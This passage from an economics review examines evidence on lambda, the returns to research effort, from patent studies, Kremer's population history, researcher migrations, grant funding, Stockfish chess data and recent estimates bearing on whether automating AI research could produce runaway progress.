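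Meta-analysts test for publication bias by checking whether imprecise studies report larger effects, since an imprecise study needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance. Sequeira and Neves find some evidence of this bias in estimates of lambda. A bias towards positive findings would make the published estimates too high on average.

The coefficient is also too high if firms expand research when a field looks promising. A separate constant for each firm does not remove this bias, because the opportunity is temporary.

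Patent counts may rise more than the number of useful ideas if firms use patents to obstruct one another. A company that expands its laboratory to surround one product with patents adds many patents but few ideas that others can use. Patents that a firm wins at a rival's expense raise the firm's own coefficient but not society's lambda.

### What research tax credits add

A research tax credit lowers the price of research for some firms but not others. Which firms qualify often has little to do with how promising their current projects are, so the credit can serve as an instrument. If eligible firms do 10 percent more research and then file 5 percent more patents than similar firms without the credit, the implied elasticity is 0.5. Firm-level estimates based on tax credits are often near 0.5.

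Economists can also infer the elasticity from how strongly firms respond to the price of research. Suppose a firm's inventions rise with its research to the power h, and each invention is worth the same to it. If the firm expands its research until the last unit just pays for itself, a 1 percent fall in the price of research raises the amount it does by about 1 / (1 − h) percent. That is 2 percent if h is 0.5 and 1.25 percent if h is 0.2. The response is smaller when h is lower because the returns to additional research diminish faster.

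This inference can err in either direction. Firms may relabel ordinary engineering as research to claim the credit, which exaggerates the response and makes h look too high. They may also need several years to recruit staff, so measuring too early makes h look too low. Comparing patents directly avoids assuming that firms choose their budgets perfectly, but relabelling then makes the estimate too low, because it raises reported research without producing more patents.

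The elasticity of 0.5 estimated from tax credits is consistent with ordinary regressions understating the effect of research. It does not show that lambda is 0.5, because the estimate measures what happens when one firm expands and its rivals do not.

### A firm's elasticity and society's

Suppose total inventions in a field rise with total research to the power 0.2, and each firm wins inventions in proportion to its share of the research. If a firm with 5 percent of the research expands its effort by 10 percent, it gains a larger share of the inventions and files about 9.6 percent more patents, so its own elasticity is close to 1. If every firm expands by 10 percent, shares stay the same and total inventions rise by only 1.9 percent. When one firm expands alone, most of its gain comes from inventions that its rivals would otherwise have made.

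Estimates from individual firms can also be too low. Suppose each firm has a limited set of good projects, so that doubling its budget raises its inventions by only 41 percent, an elasticity of 0.5. If the number of firms doubles instead, and the new ones work on different projects, total inventions double, so society's elasticity for that kind of expansion is 1. A firm-level estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on lambda.

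Evidence on spillovers helps only a little to decide which case is more common. *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, combines 501 estimates of how a firm's, industry's or country's own research affects its productivity with 983 estimates of the effect of research done elsewhere. The average spillover is positive but usually smaller than the effect of a firm's own research. Among studies with enough statistical power, it is too small to matter in practice. After adjusting for differences in study quality, however, the meta-analysis finds large spillovers among firms, industries and countries in the OECD.

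A positive average suggests that taking business from rivals does not cancel all of the benefits to others. But these studies usually relate productivity to accumulated research, and much of what they measure is therefore the benefit of past discoveries, which belongs in phi. Lambda depends on what happens when everyone does more research at the same time. Changes that affect a whole field or country at once, such as a sudden influx of researchers, are therefore more relevant than a credit that favours some firms over others.

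### Pairing the estimate with phi

Neves and Sequeira (2018) also analysed phi, the coefficient on the stock of knowledge, in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*. They find that the average phi is highly significant and around 0.8, close to but below 1. Unlike the estimates of lambda, the estimates of phi show no sign of publication bias.

A phi of 0.8 means a beta of 0.2, so pairing it with a lambda of 0.2 gives an r of 1. This is about four times the growth-ratio estimate for postwar American TFP and exactly the threshold for runaway growth in the simple model of automated software research.

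The resulting r is too sensitive to phi to be useful. With lambda at 0.2, a phi of 0.7 gives an r of 0.67, a phi of 0.9 gives 2, and a phi of 0.95 gives 4. *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), an earlier version of the analysis, reports a confidence interval for the average phi that extends above 1. When phi is 1 or more, beta is zero or negative and r no longer has its usual meaning.

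Individual studies disagree even more. Almeida and colleagues cite Ang and Madsen's phi of 0.98, estimated from 26 countries between 1870 and 2010, and Klüppel and Knott's values of 1.02 to 1.24. It is not valid to combine Ang and Madsen's phi with a lambda of 0.2, which would give an r of 10, because they estimated phi with a different equation. Theirs divides research effort by the variety of products in the economy, on the theory that a larger economy spreads its researchers across more products, and the law of motion used here does not.

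Pairing two averages also means that their errors may not cancel in r if the averages come from different sets of regressions. Much of the error does cancel when both exponents are estimated in one regression, which is the main advantage of estimating them together.

An r for patents, even if estimated perfectly, is not an r for productivity. If TFP rises by s percent whenever the patent stock rises by 1 percent, the r for TFP is s times the r for patents. An r of 1 for patents would fit the American growth ratio of 0.27 if s were 0.27, in which case doubling the patent stock would raise TFP by about 21 percent. Unlike r, lambda does not depend on the scale used to measure technology, so an estimate of lambda from patents can apply to productivity.

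## Evidence from population history and from sudden changes in the number of researchers

Nobody counted researchers before the twentieth century, but historians have estimated the world's population for much earlier periods. If everyone has some chance of coming up with a useful idea, population can stand in for research effort. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, uses population estimates from one million BC to 1990 to test growth theory. Population rose from about 125,000 to 5.3 billion over that period, which is far more variation than any series of research spending contains.

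### How population growth depends on population

The model combines two older ideas. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that more people means more potential inventors. Thomas Malthus argued that technology limits population. When farming improves, people become a little richer, more of their children survive, and population grows until income per person falls back to its old level. Together these ideas imply that a larger population invents faster, so its growth rate rises as it grows, whereas in exponential growth the rate stays constant.

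Population growth has accelerated over the long run. In Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2 percent a year. In his simplest regression, each additional billion people is associated with about half a percentage point more annual population growth.

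He also estimates the exponent that links population growth to the level of population. An exponent of 1 means that growth doubles when population doubles. Four versions of the regression give 0.91, 1.03, 1.22 and 1.43, depending on how he weights the observations and whether he includes the two most recent ones. He warns that a wide range of exponents fits almost equally well. The choice of dates also matters. In a rough check on his data, comparing 10,000 BC with 1960 gives an exponent of 0.92, while comparing 1000 BC with 1960 gives 0.65.

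The exponent is not lambda, because technology advances along with population and ideas become harder to find. Let tau be land's share of output, and suppose that the amount of land is fixed. When population doubles, each person has half as much land, so technology has to rise by a factor of 2^tau to keep income per person the same. Technology is therefore proportional to population^tau, and it grows tau times as fast as population. Substituting this into the law of motion, with population in place of research effort, gives:

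growth rate of population = constant × population^(lambda − tau × beta)

Suppose lambda is 1.2, beta is 0.6 and tau is one third. When population doubles, the contribution of research effort to technological progress rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. Technology is also 26 percent more advanced by then, which slows progress by a factor of 1.15. The net effect is that the population growth rate doubles, so the exponent is 1. A lambda of 2 and a beta of 3, with the same tau, would also give an exponent of 1.

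### Why combining two eras does not recover lambda

Modern growth data give r, the ratio of lambda to beta, and Malthusian history gives an exponent equal to lambda minus tau times beta. With a value for tau, these should be enough to find both lambda and beta. Kremer tries this, at the suggestion of the economist Robert Lucas. He assumes that technology in advanced economies grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent, so r is 2. With a tau of one third and an exponent of 1, he gets a lambda of 1.2 and a beta of 0.6.

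The answer changes completely if r comes from research effort. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy is 0.32. Because beta equals lambda divided by r, the two equations together give:

lambda = exponent / (1 − tau / r)

The table applies this formula to Kremer's lowest and highest exponents and to an exponent of 1. The arithmetic is a consistency check, not a published estimate.

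| Land's share (tau) | Exponent 0.91, r = 0.32 | Exponent 1, r = 0.32 | Exponent 1.43, r = 0.32 | Exponent 1, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 16 | 23 | 1.2 |
| One third | −22 | −24 | −34 | 1.2 |

Absurd values like 16 and −24 arise because the two equations become almost identical when tau is close to r, so tiny errors in either number change the solution a lot. Even at a tau of 0.2, lowering r from 0.32 to 0.25, a change within the statistical error of the American estimate, raises lambda from 2.7 to 5.

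Land's share is hard to estimate for ancient societies. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate, reasoning that sharecropping landlords usually take less than half the crop and even very poor economies do some work outside farming. Elsewhere he uses 0.1 as an example for an economy with capital. Trammell and Korinek put the share of all natural resources below 5 percent today, but that figure is for an industrial economy, in which few people farm.

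The choice of r is also difficult. Its value is 2 when measured against population and 0.32 when measured against research effort, which has grown much faster because a rising share of people do research. The historical exponent uses population, so 2 is the more consistent choice, but using it assumes that the growth of the research profession contributed nothing to modern technology. Using 0.32 assumes that population tracked research effort closely in the past, though it clearly has not done so since.

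The negative values in the table are still evidence about r, because population growth can accelerate in this model only if lambda exceeds tau times beta, or equivalently if r exceeds tau. If land's share, tau, was a third, an r of 0.32 is too low to produce the historical acceleration. In that case, either returns to research were higher in the past, or research effort rose faster than population.

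### A lower bound on lambda, if the model holds

Population history gives a lower bound on lambda even without a value for r. If beta is zero or positive, lambda must be at least as large as the exponent, so Kremer's estimates imply a lambda of about 0.9 or more. That conflicts with the average estimate of 0.2 from patent studies.

A negative beta is one way to avoid the bound. Kremer considers the extreme case, in which population has no effect on technology and discoveries only build on one another. To match the historical record, beta would have to be about −3, and technology would grow eight times as fast each time it doubled. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything close to that much. He concludes that beta cannot be negative unless discoveries built on one another much more strongly in the past than they do now.

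Using population to measure research effort is the more serious weakness. In a village of subsistence farmers, few people have time to experiment, and a good idea may die with its inventor. As population grew, so did cities, trade, writing and the number of specialists, so effective research effort may have grown faster than population. If it rose with the square of population, a lambda of 0.6 and a beta of 0.6 would produce the same exponent of 1 that Kremer explains with a lambda of 1.2. Nobody knows whether the square is a reasonable assumption, but it seems unreasonable to assume that the share of effort devoted to invention stayed constant from the Stone Age to the 1960s.

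Closer contact and specialisation can raise lambda above 1, whereas a rise in the share of people who have time to experiment increases research effort rather than lambda. The population record cannot separate these effects. Even if contact among scattered farmers did push lambda above 1, today's researchers already read one another's papers, so they have less to gain from more contact and more to lose from duplicating one another's work.

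The assumption of fixed income is better supported, at least for farming societies. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, test it by comparing countries whose land and technology differed for reasons unrelated to their later population. They find that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations between the years 1 and 1500, but not to noticeably higher incomes. The assumption fails for the last two centuries. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, models the change from thousands of years of nearly flat living standards to rapid growth. Kremer's regressions include much of this later period, and its fast growth rates strongly influence the unweighted regressions.

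### Fitting output instead of population

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a similar equation to the total output of the world economy. In his model, random events such as an epidemic or an early invention can change all later growth. Kremer's method adds an independent error to each observation, so it does not account for how a shock carries over into later observations. When Roodman simulates thousands of histories and applies both methods, the estimates from Kremer's method are nearly three times as spread out as those from his own.

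Roodman estimates from data since 10,000 BC that the exponent linking growth to the level of output is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Across four versions of the data, it ranges from 0.43 to 0.63. If income per person is constant, output and population grow at the same rate, so this exponent should match Kremer's, but it is only about half as large. The same reasoning would give a lower bound on lambda of 0.55 instead of 0.9, although the bound is less secure here because income per person rose later in the series.

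The standard error understates the uncertainty, since the ancient figures are partly guesses. Roodman weights his regressions using error ranges of plus or minus 100 percent for population in 10,000 BC, 75 percent in the year 1 and 25 percent in 1700. He sets income per person at 400 dollars a year in 10,000 BC, and between the few dates with estimates before 1500 he assumes that it moved with population, so the early output series adds little information to the population series. Shifting all the figures up or down together by their error ranges keeps the exponent between 0.49 and 0.62, but this does not test the effect of errors that run in opposite directions at different dates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count the historical acceleration as support for semi-endogenous growth theory, but acknowledge reasonable debate about the data and how well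 a model of gradual acceleration fits them.

Extrapolated forward, the fitted equation predicts that world output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a standard error of 8 years. Roodman treats this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, rather than as a literal forecast. The equation overpredicts growth in recent decades.

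The exponent of 0.55 is not an estimate of lambda, because Roodman's growth model sets lambda to 1. He converts the exponent into a phi of about 0.2, or a beta of 0.8. The same kind of model applied to modern American data gives a beta of 4.0. With lambda at 1, r is 1.25 in the long historical record and 0.25 in the recent one. These values are too far apart for an average to make much sense. Some part of the model, perhaps the measure of effort or the constancy of the exponents, must be wrong for at least one of the two periods.

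### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's data also contain something closer to an experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges, separating the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World. Each region then had to rely on its own inventors until around 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
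|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

The five regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools, both of which Tasmania lacked. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Kremer calculates that if size had no effect, the chance of the regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120.

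Comparing regions is more informative about lambda than the world time series. In the model, two regions with equal population density have equally advanced technology, but the larger region has more people to improve it. Its technology therefore advances faster, by a factor equal to the ratio of the two areas raised to the power lambda, whatever beta is. The world time series lacks this contrast because the world's population cannot grow without becoming denser.

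Kremer tests the case in which lambda is 1 and beta is 0. He sets the speed of progress to match the Old World and assumes that every region started at 0.031 people per square kilometre. The model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual density. The Americas were therefore much more densely populated than their size would suggest if lambda were 1.

In the same equations, a lambda of about 0.4 fits both the Old World and the Americas if beta is 0. If the exponent on density is 1, as in Kremer's long series, lambda is about 0.1, but beta is then strongly negative. The economist David Romer pointed out to Kremer that a lambda below 1 with a phi above 1 could match the Americas, and Kremer replied that this combination would not match modern data.

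These values deserve little weight because the two regions differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming, as well as in size. The population estimate for the Americas is also at the low end of the published range, and a higher one would lower lambda further. But the values show that the apparent lower bound of 0.9 depends on the time series, and that a comparison at a given level of technology can give a much lower value.

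### Sudden arrivals of researchers

Wars and political collapses have sometimes moved researchers between countries within a few years. These events are better suited to measuring lambda than trends are, because research effort changes before technology has had time to change. If a field's effort rises by 10 percent and its pace of progress by 4 percent relative to a similar field, lambda is ln(1.04)/ln(1.10), or about 0.41.

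Beta has only a small effect at first. Suppose a field that advances by 2 percent a year gains 10 percent more effort, with lambda at 0.4 and beta at 1. After five years, the field is about 0.4 percent further ahead than it would have been without the extra effort, and the increased difficulty of finding new ideas has offset only about a tenth of the initial increase in its rate of progress. Reverse causation is also less of a concern than it is with research budgets. The emigration of Soviet mathematicians, for example, was not caused by an approaching breakthrough in American mathematics.

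George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) studied that migration in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, over 300 of them to the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed largely apart from the West and was concentrated in particular fields, so Borjas and Doran could compare American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not. Those with heavy overlap became less productive after 1992. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write highly influential papers. The Soviet arrivals made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the arrivals greatly increased total output.

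Taken at face value, this suggests a lambda near zero, but the Americans' productivity would fall with any lambda below 1. If a field grows by 10 percent and lambda is 0.4, average output per researcher falls by about 6 percent and total output rises by about 4 percent, which would be easy to miss in publication data. The number of researchers may also have risen by less than the number of arrivals, because universities had a limited number of posts. If eight Americans leave research for every ten Soviet mathematicians who arrive, a 10 percent influx adds only 2 percent to research effort, so total output would hardly change even if lambda were 1. The result may therefore reflect a shortage of jobs more than a shortage of new theorems to prove.

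By contrast, the arrival of chemists who fled Nazi Germany increased American patenting in their fields. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared American patenting in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patents by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing in America, Moser, Voena and Waldinger also used the earlier fields of all the chemists whom the Nazis dismissed as an instrument, and again found a substantial increase.

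The émigrés achieved this mainly by attracting new researchers to their fields, not by making existing inventors more productive. Calculating lambda from the 31 percent increase requires knowing how much total research effort rose. If effort also rose by 31 percent, lambda is 1. If it doubled, lambda is 0.39, and if it quadrupled, lambda is 0.19. The émigrés also brought knowledge that American chemists lacked, so their arrival raised the level of technology as well as research effort. A sudden arrival is useful for measuring lambda only if it raises effort alone.

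### Sudden changes in funding

Research grants offer a larger sample, because agencies fund some applicants and narrowly reject others. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared these two groups among people who applied between 1980 and 2000 to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent.

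If the grant doubled a scientist's research resources, the implied elasticity is about 0.1. But Jacob and Lefgren suggest that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. If recipients had only 15 percent more resources than rejected applicants, the implied elasticity is nearly 0.5. As with the émigré chemists, the study measures the change in output much better than the change in effort.

Money is also only one input to research. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, surveyed professors at about 150 American institutions and modelled their output as a product of funding and time. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for another dollar of research funding, but 68 dollars to do one hour less administrative work. If time is the scarcer input, an estimate based on grants that leave professors' schedules unchanged captures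 only the effect of funding and understates lambda.

### From one field to all of research

Local experiments can overstate lambda when researchers move between fields. Suppose two fields are the same size and 10 percent of the researchers in one move to the other. With a lambda of 0.4, output rises by about 4 percent in the field that gains researchers and falls by about 4 percent in the field that loses them. An analyst who uses the field that lost researchers as an unaffected comparison will attribute the whole 8 percent gap to a 10 percent rise in effort and estimate a lambda of about 0.84. This could have happened in chemistry if the émigrés drew inventors away from the comparison fields. In mathematics, the bias could run the other way if displaced Americans moved into fields with few Soviet arrivals and raised output there.

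The estimate of lambda also depends on how productive the newcomers are. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that, within a major field, a scientist at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Emigrants who find academic posts abroad are unlikely to be typical. If arrivals add 5 percent to the headcount but are three times as productive as the average researcher, effort rises by 15 percent. With a true lambda of 0.4, measuring effort by headcount would then give an estimate of about 1.15.

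Output, like effort, is hard to count. Bertolotti and colleagues cite an earlier description of the scientific paper as an "elastic yardstick" of achievement. If journals publish a fixed number of pages, an influx of mathematicians raises the standard for publication instead of the number of papers, and lambda appears to be zero even if the field is proving more and better theorems. Counting highly cited papers has a similar problem, because authors can cite only a limited number of papers.

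These estimates also describe the short run, when lambda may be lower than it is over decades. Lambda for a gradual national expansion of research could therefore be higher than the arrival of the Soviet mathematicians suggests. It could also be lower than the evidence on chemists suggests, because a country that expands every field at once cannot fill its new posts with researchers from other fields.

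## Estimates from chess and other software, including a value near 0.4

Software data avoid some of the problems that make national growth data uninformative about lambda. Researchers can run old and new versions of a program on the same machine and measure the improvement directly. Developers can add a useful change soon after someone thinks of it, which largely removes the long delays between research and results. Work on a program can also decrease while the program keeps improving, so analysts can compare periods of high and low effort at similar levels of technology.

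Few programs have records detailed enough to estimate lambda from. Erdil and colleagues used those of Stockfish, an open-source chess program among the strongest in the world, and estimated a lambda of 0.39. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls their work the most detailed study to date of the returns to software research.

### From chess ratings to efficiency

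Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which summarise their results against one another. A player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64 percent on average. A faster computer makes a chess program stronger, so a gain in rating can be converted into an equivalent gain in speed. Erdil and colleagues multiply efficiency by exp(gain / 143), so a program that gains 99 points counts as twice as efficient, playing as well as the old version would on a computer twice as fast. If this conversion is off by a constant factor, beta and r will be wrong but lambda will not.

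This gives 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and the early 2020s. Erdil and colleagues measure research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes.

They then fit a version of the law of motion that allows for luck. In the original law, A^beta rises each day in proportion to that day's E^lambda. In this version, efficiency changes by a random amount, upwards on average, at each tick of a clock whose speed is proportional to E^lambda. If lambda is 0.39, doubling the number of tests makes the clock run 31 percent faster. They estimate lambda, beta and the parameters for luck by finding the values that make the actual record most probable.

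Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. If the model assumed that luck followed a normal distribution, so large a jump would be almost impossible, and fitting it could distort the estimates of lambda and beta. Erdil and colleagues therefore use a distribution that occasionally produces large upward jumps. Jumps like the one in 2020 are still uncommon in simulations of the fitted model.

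### The estimate and its precision

The best fit for lambda is 0.392, with a standard error of 0.079. Beta is 0.476, with a standard error of 0.066, so each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about 28 percent. Their ratio, r, is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. In the American data, the estimate of r was far more precise than that of lambda. Here the standard error is about a fifth of the estimate for both, because testing and efficiency did not rise in step.

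Erdil and colleagues also tested whether the data are consistent with a lambda of zero. The p-value is 0.004 for chess, compared with 0.13 for the American economy, so the chess data give statistically significant evidence that more testing is associated with faster progress.

How well the record distinguishes a lambda of 0.4 from 0.2 depends on the standard error, and the published figure of 0.079 may be too small. It gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.55 and makes the data about 19 times as probable under 0.4 as under 0.2. But an estimate five standard errors above zero should have a p-value below one in a million, not 0.004. A p-value of 0.004 normally corresponds to about 2.9 standard errors, which would make the standard error about 0.14. The confidence interval would then run from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, and the data would be only two or three times as probable under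 0.4 as under 0.2. These rough calculations assume normally distributed errors.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, so dividing the two growth rates would have given an r of 2.4. This is nearly three times the fitted value and above 1, the threshold for runaway growth, while the fitted value is below it. The ratio is higher because efficiency was growing much faster than growth in testing could sustain. With the fitted exponents, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 19 percent a year if testing kept growing by 23 percent.

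### Why the chess estimate could be wrong

A test uses a lot of computing power and an unknown amount of human thought. Someone had to think of the change being tested, but developers can also run more tests when they have more computers to try variations on the same idea. The bias in the estimate depends on how developers' thinking changed as testing increased. Suppose thinking and testing contribute equally to research effort. If developers thought no harder when the number of tests rose, the estimate includes only the half of lambda that comes from testing, and the true value is 0.78. If their thinking increased by 2 percent for every 1 percent increase in tests, the true value is 0.26.

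This uncertainty matters for AI forecasts because a software intelligence explosion would increase cognitive labour while computing power stayed fixed. If the number of Fishtest tests rose mainly because more computers became available, the chess data come from almost the opposite case.

Reverse causation is a concern here too. The neural network, for example, probably gave developers many new improvements to try, so testing and progress could have risen together even if the extra tests contributed little. Erdil and colleagues looked for a convincing instrumental variable but did not find one. They acknowledge that correcting for this problem could overturn their finding that testing has a significant effect.

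Stockfish is also a single program, and its developers can borrow ideas from other chess engines and from machine learning. If those ideas arrive at a steady rate, progress responds less to the project's own tests than it would without them, so the estimate of lambda is too low.

The model also fits new data only slightly better than one without research effort. Erdil and colleagues fitted two models to the first 80 percent of the record, one with lambda set to zero and one with lambda free to vary. The remaining 20 percent was about 16 times as probable under the model with a free lambda. That is a modest advantage across some 50 observations, and they call the evidence weaker than they would like. They chose the 80 percent cutoff so that the fitted portion would include the 2020 jump. With an earlier cutoff, the comparison would mostly have depended on which model happened to allow for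 larger jumps.

Finally, the results depend on an assumption about luck. Developers who run tests on the same day might share their luck, perhaps because they are all building on the same new idea, or each test might succeed or fail independently. Erdil and colleagues warn that choices like this substantially affect estimates of lambda, beta and r. The standard error of 0.079 is calculated under one such choice, so it does not include this uncertainty.

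### Four fields with one measurement each

For most kinds of software, the only available figure is an average rate of progress over several years or decades. Erdil and colleagues used such averages for four fields: computer vision; reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error; SAT solvers, which try to satisfy a set of logical conditions; and linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field.

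One average growth rate cannot determine three unknowns, so they used Bayesian statistics. They began with a prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data, and updated it with the data. The table gives the median of each resulting distribution, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Lambda | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before any data | – | 1.0 (0.08 to 12.7) | 1.0 (0.03 to 37.5) |
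| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 (0.29 to 6.0) | 1.4 (0.82 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.5 (0.27 to 6.7) | 1.6 (0.46 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 2.1 (0.39 to 11.3) | 3.5 (1.28 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.3 (0.22 to 5.8) | 1.1 (0.25 to 3.1) |

The data are fairly informative about r. In computer vision, the top of the interval for r is only three times the bottom, compared with about 1,400 times in the prior. The interval for lambda also narrows, from a 163-fold range to a 21-fold one, but nearly all of this comes from combining the prior with the estimate of r.

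Suppose the computer vision data had shown only that r is exactly 1.44. Lambda would then have to be 1.44 times beta, so a very high or very low lambda would require a similarly extreme beta. The prior treats extreme values of either exponent as unlikely, which makes an extreme lambda even less likely. The resulting median for lambda is 1.2, with a 90 percent interval of 0.27 to 5.3, close to the published median of 1.4 and interval of 0.29 to 6.0.

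Under the same assumption, the median of lambda is the square root of r. This explains why SAT solvers have the highest lambda in the table. Their efficiency grew quickly relative to the number of authors, which implies a high r, and the prior divides that between a high lambda and a low beta. A lambda of 0.2 lies just below all four intervals, mainly because the prior makes the very small beta it would require unlikely, so these results are not evidence against 0.2 or 0.4.

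Even the estimates of r rely on little data. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from combining Moore's law with a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The computer vision figure measures the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a program needs. Neither directly measures the computing power needed to run a trained system, which determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support.

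Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result than to these four because the chess data are better. It regards an r slightly below 1 for chess as weak evidence against runaway progress in AI software, but considers it very plausible that r exceeds 1 for software in general. It also notes that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, software progress could slow once computing power stopped growing.

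### Newer estimates of the returns to AI research

Research since 2024 has concentrated on estimating r for AI itself. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the single-observation method to language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill do not claim to have measured lambda. They describe earlier estimates of lambda above 1 as unrealistic and say the data are too limited to estimate the individual exponents well, though they hope the ratio of the exponents, r, is more reliable.

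They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models rose about threefold. Computing power accounts for roughly two thirds of research costs, so they give it two thirds of the weight in their measure of effort. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, while counting staff alone would give 1.29.

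Under this weighting, the share of research effort that comes from cognitive labour, alpha, is one third. If computing power were fixed, the returns to cognitive labour would therefore be about 0.3. The same adjustment brings all of Ho and Whitfill's other central estimates below 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a related concern about all the estimates from this period: computing power and software improved together, so some gains that appear to come from research may have depended on larger computers. This would make estimates of r too high. Attributing all progress to staff would also inflate an estimate of lambda, by about 35 percent with OpenAI's growth rates and a one-third share for labour.

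In Tadepalli's model, better AI can speed up AI research by becoming able to do more research tasks or by doing the same tasks with less computing power. Runaway progress requires returns above 1 on both. His central estimates of these returns are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of his simulations, but he declines to interpret this figure as a probability. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

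The efficiency figure is a rough ratio of two growth rates. The numerator pools four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient, which range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year, and the denominator is the growth of staff at leading AI companies. The periods also differ, since the most relevant efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff data begin in late 2022.

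Lambda appears in Tadepalli's equations but is not one of the six quantities he varies in his simulations, because his conditions for runaway progress depend on it only through its ratio to beta. He states that lambda cannot be estimated from the data separately from the model's other elasticities. National growth data have the same problem, though they cover several decades and his data cover about three years.

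Even the estimate of r depends on lambda if progress was not steady during those years. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have accelerated software progress. If the growth rate of efficiency was itself rising by 10 percent a year, the correction for unsteady progress described earlier would raise Tadepalli's estimate of r from 1.07 to about 1.5 if lambda is 0.4, and to about 2.6 if it is 0.2.

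### Separating computing power from labour

The chess tests combine computing power with human thought, and staff counts leave computing power out. Interpreting either as research effort requires knowing how well labour can replace computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

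They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a company shifts between labour and computing power when their relative price changes. An elasticity above 1 means the two are substitutes, so researchers can make up for scarce computing power by designing better experiments. An elasticity below 1 means they are complements, so a shortage of computing power eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers there are.

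The result depends on what counts as the second input. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their use of it so much that it took up a growing share of their research costs. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computing power would be substitutes. But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu use the number of such experiments as the input, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

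The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu knew how computing was split between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024, when the ratio was one to three, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments. It also puts almost the same quantity on both sides of the second regression, which uses training computing to explain research computing per employee. Many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the staff counts include people who do no research.

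Whitfill and Wu's method could not estimate lambda even with better data. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest combination of staff and computing power for the amount of research it wants to do. Lambda determines how much progress that research produces, but the cheapest combination is the same whether lambda is 0.2 or 1, so lambda drops out of the equation they estimate.

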